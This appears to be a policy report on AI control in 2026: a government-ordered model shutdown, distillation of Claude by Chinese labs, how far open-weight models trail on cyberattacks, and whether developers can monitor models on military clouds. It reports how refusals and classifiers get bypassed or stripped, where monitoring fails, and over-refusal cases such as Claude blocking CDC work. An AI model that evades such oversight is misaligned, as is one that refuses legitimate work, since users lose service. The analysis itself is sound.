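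According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, British MP Al Carns said the country's hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider.

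European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that AI had become as essential as electricity, and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. According to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026), the shutdown strengthened calls in India for open models and a national AI fund of $5 billion a year.

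The concern continued after the shutdown ended. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reiners (2026) wrote the same month in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the episode was still adding to Europe's desire for its own AI.

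A provider could promise to resist such orders. RUSI points to Microsoft, which has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit takes much longer than a recall. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because users only interact with the models remotely. Anthropic still complied the same evening, so customers would have lost access even if a court had later ruled in its favour.

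Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready. In June, many could switch to Opus 4.8 and lose only Fable 5's extra ability. A second American provider would help if one company failed, but the US government could send both the same order. Europe has few other choices at the frontier. Nolan reports that Mistral's models lag behind American ones and that the US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On 3 June, just before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity, but this would take five to seven years.

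### Why an irrevocable release is no simple answer

If a government downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the US cannot switch off that copy by sending the developer a letter, though it could stop the developer from publishing updates or later versions.

A downloaded open model would also keep working if researchers found that it gave reliable help with biological weapons. The developer could publish a warning and a safer version, and responsible users might switch, but the people who most wanted the dangerous version would have every reason to keep it. American control and a recall both depend on somebody being able to switch the model off, so countries that choose open models to escape that control also give up the protection of a recall, including when the danger comes from users in other countries.

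Customers who stay with hosted models can still ask for limits on how governments use the power to switch them off. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to disclose their evidence to the developer, use the mildest measure that would work, and allow a quick appeal. It would make arbitrary recalls less likely, but a British hospital would still depend on a law that only Americans could change.

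## Copying a model through its answers, and turning to open models instead

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, other companies can reproduce the model's abilities. They can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, or develop the same abilities through their own research. If one of them then publishes its model's weights, anyone can use those abilities, and the first developer can't monitor them, check their accounts or withdraw their access. American developers spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of distillation, and some of the accused companies make the leading open-weight models.

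### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company sends it many tasks and records the answers. It then adjusts the weights of a second model, the "student", to make the recorded answer to each task more probable. If x is a task, y is the recorded answer and θ is the student's weights, the goal is to minimise the sum of −log p(y | x, θ) over all the recorded pairs. The company doesn't need the original model's weights, and the student can have a completely different architecture.

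The student usually gains only part of the original's ability. It improves mainly on the kinds of task the collected answers cover, so a million programming answers will do little to improve its chemistry. A small student may also be unable to match a large model. A company can also use the hosted model to write practice tasks, or to grade the student's attempts so that training rewards the better ones.

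Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about competitors who distill a developer's models without permission.

Distillation cannot copy the original model's classifiers, logs and account rules, because they are separate from its answers. The distilled model may learn some refusals if the collected answers include them, but the company training it can leave those out or add refusals of its own. The new developer therefore chooses the distilled model's safeguards, and if it publishes the weights, users can remove them.

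### Anthropic's account of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but says the companies reached Claude through resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts. Together, the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

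| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Programming and tool use by agents |

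Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. Many of the requests were also harmless in themselves, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic noticed them because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly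 half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these attributions.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It shares technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and has tightened checks on the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that the resellers most often exploited. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which will be difficult because customers and copiers both want good answers.

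### Later accusations and the replies

The reported scale of copying grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu among the others. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM series of open-weight models.

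US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

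Better account checks would not stop some of the methods in the September report. Laboratories bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and some silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that the trade in conversations is much harder to deal with. The person who had the original conversation may be a genuine customer, and closing their account would not recover a transcript already sold.

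Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when it covered the June accusation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. The industry does use distillation, but that doesn't address the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale.

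### How much the copying contributed

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. EconoTimes points out that neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have measured how much. Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise this dependence, because it competes with the accused companies, supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, and argues that distillation explains why those restrictions seem not to work.

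The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek accounted for only 1% of the February total, but a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a student model more than a million routine ones. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models.

Other explanations are plausible too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, judged that the simplest explanation for the model's strength was that Z.ai is very good at building models. The GLM series dates from March 2021, well before ChatGPT. An experienced laboratory also learns more from copied answers than a novice would, so skill and copying may both have contributed.

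### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Several groups measure how long open-weight models take to match earlier hosted models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. A stricter version requires the open-weight model to have the higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

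Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers, as it did for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and hosted models only on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* combined 70 short tasks with longer attacks on simulated networks, and its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used new simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's results for particular abilities, including a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on photos of furniture assembly. Its cyber result comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

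| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Open-weight models, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
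| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyberattacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months | AISI |

The groups define the gap differently, so the table doesn't show a trend from one row to the next. AISI's results are the most consistent over time. It measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, then 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and says the gap has broadly held since.

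The gap also varies from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Public tests probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can tune their models to those tests. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Claude Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, so an open-weight model may be further behind the best closed models than these figures suggest.

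None of these measurements covers biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. AISI warns that its results on cyberattacks can't be used to judge other abilities.

### How long withholding the weights delays access

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, and the best open-weight model reaches the same level g months later. If the developer publishes the hosted model's weights at once, anyone can use the ability without restrictions. If it withholds them and no one steals them, most people get unrestricted access only when the open-weight model catches up, about g months later.

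Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to invited users on 9 June 2026. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model 148 days later. AISI found that this model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. For attacks on networks like these, withholding the weights of Mythos 5 delayed unrestricted access by a little under five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

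The calculation assumes that the developer's choices do not affect g, but they can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competitors would need nine months to reach an ability on their own but only six if they can distil a hosted model. Hosting the model then delays unrestricted access by six months compared with publishing the weights, but brings it forward by three months compared with keeping the model inside the company. The more copying contributes to open-weight models, the less protection a developer gets from hosting a model publicly, even if its weights are perfectly secure.

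Publishing weights would probably also shorten the next gap. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5's weights, Moonshot could have fine-tuned the model or studied how it worked, and might have reached the following level of ability sooner. The gap was measured while the leading American developers were withholding their best weights, so it may understate how much withholding them over several generations of models delays open-weight developers.

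Hardware delays some users further. The best open-weight models need powerful servers, which a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. An individual who wants to avoid rented servers may therefore wait longer than g months.

### What defenders can do with the time

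AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can look for weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations this opportunity. After defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because the change shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A few months is long enough to improve that process for a browser, but it may not be for a hospital that has to test each update before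 installing it on medical equipment.

Defenses against other dangers take much longer to prepare. Companies that print DNA could improve their screening of orders within months, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine normally takes years. A six-month delay could therefore be very useful against a cyberattack but nearly useless against a new pathogen.

Open-weight developers can also provide a little time by delaying the release of a model's weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Such a delay would help defenders most if they could use the model during it.

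### Who has moved to self-hosted models

Cisco Talos claims that state-sponsored hackers banned by frontier developers moved their research to models they hosted themselves, but it gives no example. The fully automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 is better evidence, since the attackers used models on local hardware as well as frontier models. But that case doesn't show whether they used local models because of a ban or to save money.

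Evidence that attackers switch to open models will always be scarce, because no provider has logs of what people do with downloaded weights. Published cases of misuse come mainly from companies that monitor their own hosted models, so they would include few such switches even if many had occurred.

Those cases show that many attackers still want hosted models. The ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen API keys in 2026, when they could have downloaded an open-weight model only a few months behind. Their choice suggests that they found hosted models more attractive than self-hosting, despite the safeguards. It does not prove that they needed Claude's extra ability, because a stolen key also provides free computing.

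Security teams have a different reason to turn to open models, which is that cloud models may refuse to help with their work. When its usual cloud model refused to help investigate the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2. Cisco Talos recommends that other organisations prepare for the same problem. It suggests that they could run an unrestricted model on their own machines, rent servers from a company that adds no refusals, or automatically send refused requests to a smaller model they control. A whole industry could also share a model. Cisco has a commercial interest in this advice, since it has released its own open-weight models for finding software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its proposals also have drawbacks, because buying suitable chips can take months and few security teams have staff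 who can run a large model.

Government agencies often want open-weight models to gain control rather than to avoid refusals. Under the arrangement between Palantir and Nvidia that Mitchell reported, US agencies can keep improving a model with data from live operations without sending that data to an outside company. The Pentagon's May 2026 list of suppliers for its classified networks includes both open-weight developers and developers that offer their best models only in the cloud. If one model refuses an official's request, the official may be able to use another on the same network, in which case the first developer's safeguards would affect only which model does the task.

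US agencies that rule out Chinese models have to wait longer for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether restriction only moves misuse elsewhere

Cisco Talos argues that attackers no longer need to defeat a hosted model's safeguards, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Tests by the two government institutes support the claim about refusals. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop a working attack on a known flaw. If an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, closing the attacker's Anthropic account achieves very little.

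Whether an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker depends on the target. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes asked models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Withholding a better model does little to protect small, weakly defended businesses, since the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack them on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

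The difference was much larger on harder tasks. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing. The best models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. An attacker who needed that ability in July could not have obtained it by downloading Kimi K3. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which used different tasks, suggest that open-weight models had improved considerably by November.

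Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, measures models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail the best hosted models by about 5.7 months. An attacker limited to open-weight models can therefore manage tasks about half as long as those an attacker with full use of the best hosted models can manage. Withholding weights preserves that difference as long as the gap and the rate of progress stay the same, but the tasks that both attackers can manage keep getting longer.

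Cost is a weaker obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who wanted privacy would have to pay for servers instead. Even so, a group that can afford to attack companies is unlikely to give up over the price. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried because GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain.

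The disagreement is partly about whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is strongest for organisations that are slow to repair their systems, while Delangue's is stronger for companies such as Hugging Face, whose staff can use a new model during an attack.

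Both sides have reason to care about how governments treat open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open ones. If that remains so, the framework could cover a dangerous ability while a hosted model's safeguards restrict it, but not once an open-weight model makes it available to everyone.

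## When the customer runs the cloud

OpenAI's assurances about military use of its models rest on the inference that because the models run in a cloud, OpenAI can see misuse and stop it. This is true only if the developer operates the cloud or keeps working access to it. Governments also run clouds, and a developer may be unable to see or stop misuse of a model on a government's servers.

For working access, the developer's staff must be able to see requests, or at least a classifier's scores for them, and the developer's decisions must take effect on the servers. If its decisions don't take effect there, the developer could discover misuse but would have to ask the operator to stop it. A developer that could switch the model off without seeing requests or scores would not know when to do so. On a classified network, the developer's staff also need security clearances before they can look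 at anything.

### Who holds each power

| Arrangement | Who can read requests | Who can block them | Who can replace the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Commercial cloud company's service | Cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows it | Cloud company, using any classifiers the developer supplies | Developer supplies a new version, cloud company installs it | Cloud company, including at the developer's request |
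| AWS AI Factory | Customer | Customer, or automatic classifiers on site | AWS and the developer | AWS, the developer or the customer |
| Anthropic's Claude Gov on military systems | The Department of War and its contractors | The Department and its contractors | Anthropic trains a new version, the Department decides whether to install it | The Department and its contractors |
| OpenAI's classified deployment, as OpenAI describes it | Not stated | OpenAI runs the classifiers, but has not said whether they block | Not stated | Not stated, though OpenAI may end the contract |
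| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them | Whoever runs them |

The table leaves out trained refusals, which travel with the weights.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the June 2026 recall plausible, but Anthropic could not have carried out such a recall on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

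OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The agreement covers classified systems at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI lists three "red lines": no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

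OpenAI says it protects these limits in several ways besides existing law. The deployment is cloud-only, and OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps "full discretion" over it. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The contract also sets limits, and OpenAI has not supplied models without safety training. By contrast, OpenAI says, other developers had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

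OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than the red lines. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy already requires human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a person's approval under existing rules. Neither clause adds a new rule, but both give OpenAI a contractual claim if the Department breaks the existing ones.

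The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Department added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government buys from companies. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

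OpenAI says that future changes in law or policy will not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published language cites the Department's directive on autonomy in weapons by date, 25 January 2023. But the clause that depends on what "Department policy" requires has no date, so the two sides could disagree about which version of the policy applies. This could matter in practice because a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, calls for an update to that directive, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

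### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI claims that its deployment will let it "independently verify" that the Department respects the red lines. Its statement omits the details needed to test this claim. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract. It did not say who operates the servers, whether its classifiers block requests or only flag them, or whether its cleared staff can read what the classifiers flag. It also did not say what would happen if the Department wanted to keep running a model after OpenAI objected.

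Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because parts of the system are classified and a full description of the classifiers would help people evade them. But the verification is independent only of the Department, so everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's account.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms, though it does not expect that to happen. Ending a contract does not by itself stop a model from running on someone else's servers. The government might also refuse to let a supplier leave. Three days before OpenAI reached its agreement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

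### What Anthropic could do on military servers

Much more is public about Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, because Anthropic sued the government and both sides had to submit evidence. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her 27 August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In a deployment, Anthropic only provided the model to the Department or a main defence contractor, and could not see the prompts after that. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, the monitor could not intervene.

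Anthropic also could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The model did not change on its own, and Anthropic could not patch it the way a software company patches a program. To change its behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model. Cloud providers and the Department then tested the replacement without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. Anthropic had told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

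Claude Gov therefore met the definition of cloud-only deployment, even though its developer could neither see misuse nor stop it. These facts also support OpenAI's remark that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies, but they do not show that OpenAI's own arrangement works better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news outlet published. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so it is not strong evidence either.

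### Contractual and technical limits

Anthropic's policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

A technical limit, such as a classifier that blocks a request, works at the moment of use. A contractual limit gives the developer a claim against a customer who breaks it, but the developer first has to find out about the breach. Without logs, Anthropic could learn of one only from the press or from people involved.

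An episode in January 2026 shows how awkward this can be. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts news reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic itself put those reports into the court record. The Department took an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to the use. Nobody in the Department identified anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

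Trained refusals are a technical limit that still works when the model runs on a customer's servers. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Refusals can thus constrain a government user even if the developer has no remote access. But they apply to the kinds of request the developer anticipated in training, and a developer that cannot see the prompts has more difficulty learning where refusals fail or block legitimate work.

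### How the dispute reached the courts

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic believed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

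The Department's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If Anthropic had been able to disable Claude or change its behaviour, it would have had part of the working access that cloud-only deployment is supposed to provide.

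By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and violated the procurement law. She gave Anthropic judgment on all its claims except one about the separation of powers and some against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

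Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It was reviewing the designation under the other law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
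| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Result | Judgment largely for Anthropic | 2–1 for the Department |

### How the appeals court saw Anthropic's control

The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed to Claude's training and did not need to find a hidden switch. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the judges answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version.

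This fairly describes a real but slow power. The Department can test a new version and reject it, but then it has to keep using an ageing model or find another supplier. Open-weight models match the previous best hosted ones within months, so an ageing model soon loses its advantage. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Department considered authorised.

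However, a developer does not learn how anyone is using the current model by training the next one. The majority's argument is consistent with the facts in the California order, and it does not support the idea that a developer can monitor a model because it runs in a cloud.

The majority also held that motive was irrelevant. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges read "manipulate" to include skilful control and "deny" to include declining to allow something. On that reading, an open refusal on principle can fall within those terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

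Her warning is a problem for OpenAI. If OpenAI really can run and update classifiers on the Department's systems, it can deny the Department a use of the model faster than Anthropic ever could. OpenAI's position differs because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. But if its classifiers blocked something that the Department's lawyers considered lawful, the Department could cite the September ruling against OpenAI, since a safeguard that works against the customer looks much like a supply chain risk under the majority's definition. The Department would also have a stronger technical case than it had against Anthropic.

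Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems.

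### Google and the May agreements

Google signed its own classified agreement in April 2026, which reportedly lets the government have the safety settings adjusted. If so, Google could have complete technical access and run every classifier itself, yet still have to loosen one at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety stack, so the two agreements appear to differ on this point.

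On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Having more suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. OpenAI asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but that offer would not oblige companies to insist on running their own safeguards, and any that did could lose work to a less demanding competitor.

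Federal policy is moving in the same direction. According to Just Security, NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to limit the power of commercial entities. Future agreements may therefore leave developers with less control than OpenAI says it has, even if they all describe a cloud-only deployment.

### What a classifier can verify

If OpenAI has all the access it claims, its classifiers score every request and its staff see the results. A classifier can judge the text of a request and the model's answer, but the contract's limits mostly depend on facts about the people using the system.

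| Contract limit | What a classifier might see | What it might not know |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of weapons where the rules require human control | A request to choose a target, or a command to a weapon | Whether an officer reviewed the choice |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Names, messages or location records | Who the people are, where the records came from and why the user wants them |
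| No high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval | A recommendation about someone | Whether anybody considered it before acting |

In a hypothetical case, analysts send 1,000 requests to rank possible targets in images. An officer will review the ranking before anyone fires in 990 cases, and nobody will in the other ten. If the two groups of requests look alike, the classifier cannot tell them apart. To catch eight of the ten on average, it would have to flag 80% of all requests, including 792 that followed the rules. More training would not help, because the requests don't show whether an officer will review the ranking.

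The Department could attach a signed record of approval to each request. A classifier could confirm that the record existed and matched the target, but not that the approving officer had studied the images rather than just clicked a button. The Department would also control the records, so OpenAI would be checking one of the Department's statements against another.

Cleared staff could ask questions that a classifier cannot, if the Department let them see enough of an operation to know what to ask. They would still have to decide whether a use was lawful, and even lawyers who know all the facts can disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, allows a particular search. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but the parts that OpenAI has published do not specify who settles such a disagreement while the system is running.

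Classifiers are more useful against abuses that are large or explicit. A request to build profiles of a million named Americans would be hard to mistake for ordinary work. So would a series of smaller requests with the same result, if the developer could examine them together. OpenAI's claim to independent verification is therefore more plausible for mass surveillance than for the approval of a single strike. OpenAI also argues separately that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device.

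### The case against a vendor veto

The Department has good reasons not to want a supplier that can stop its software during a war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

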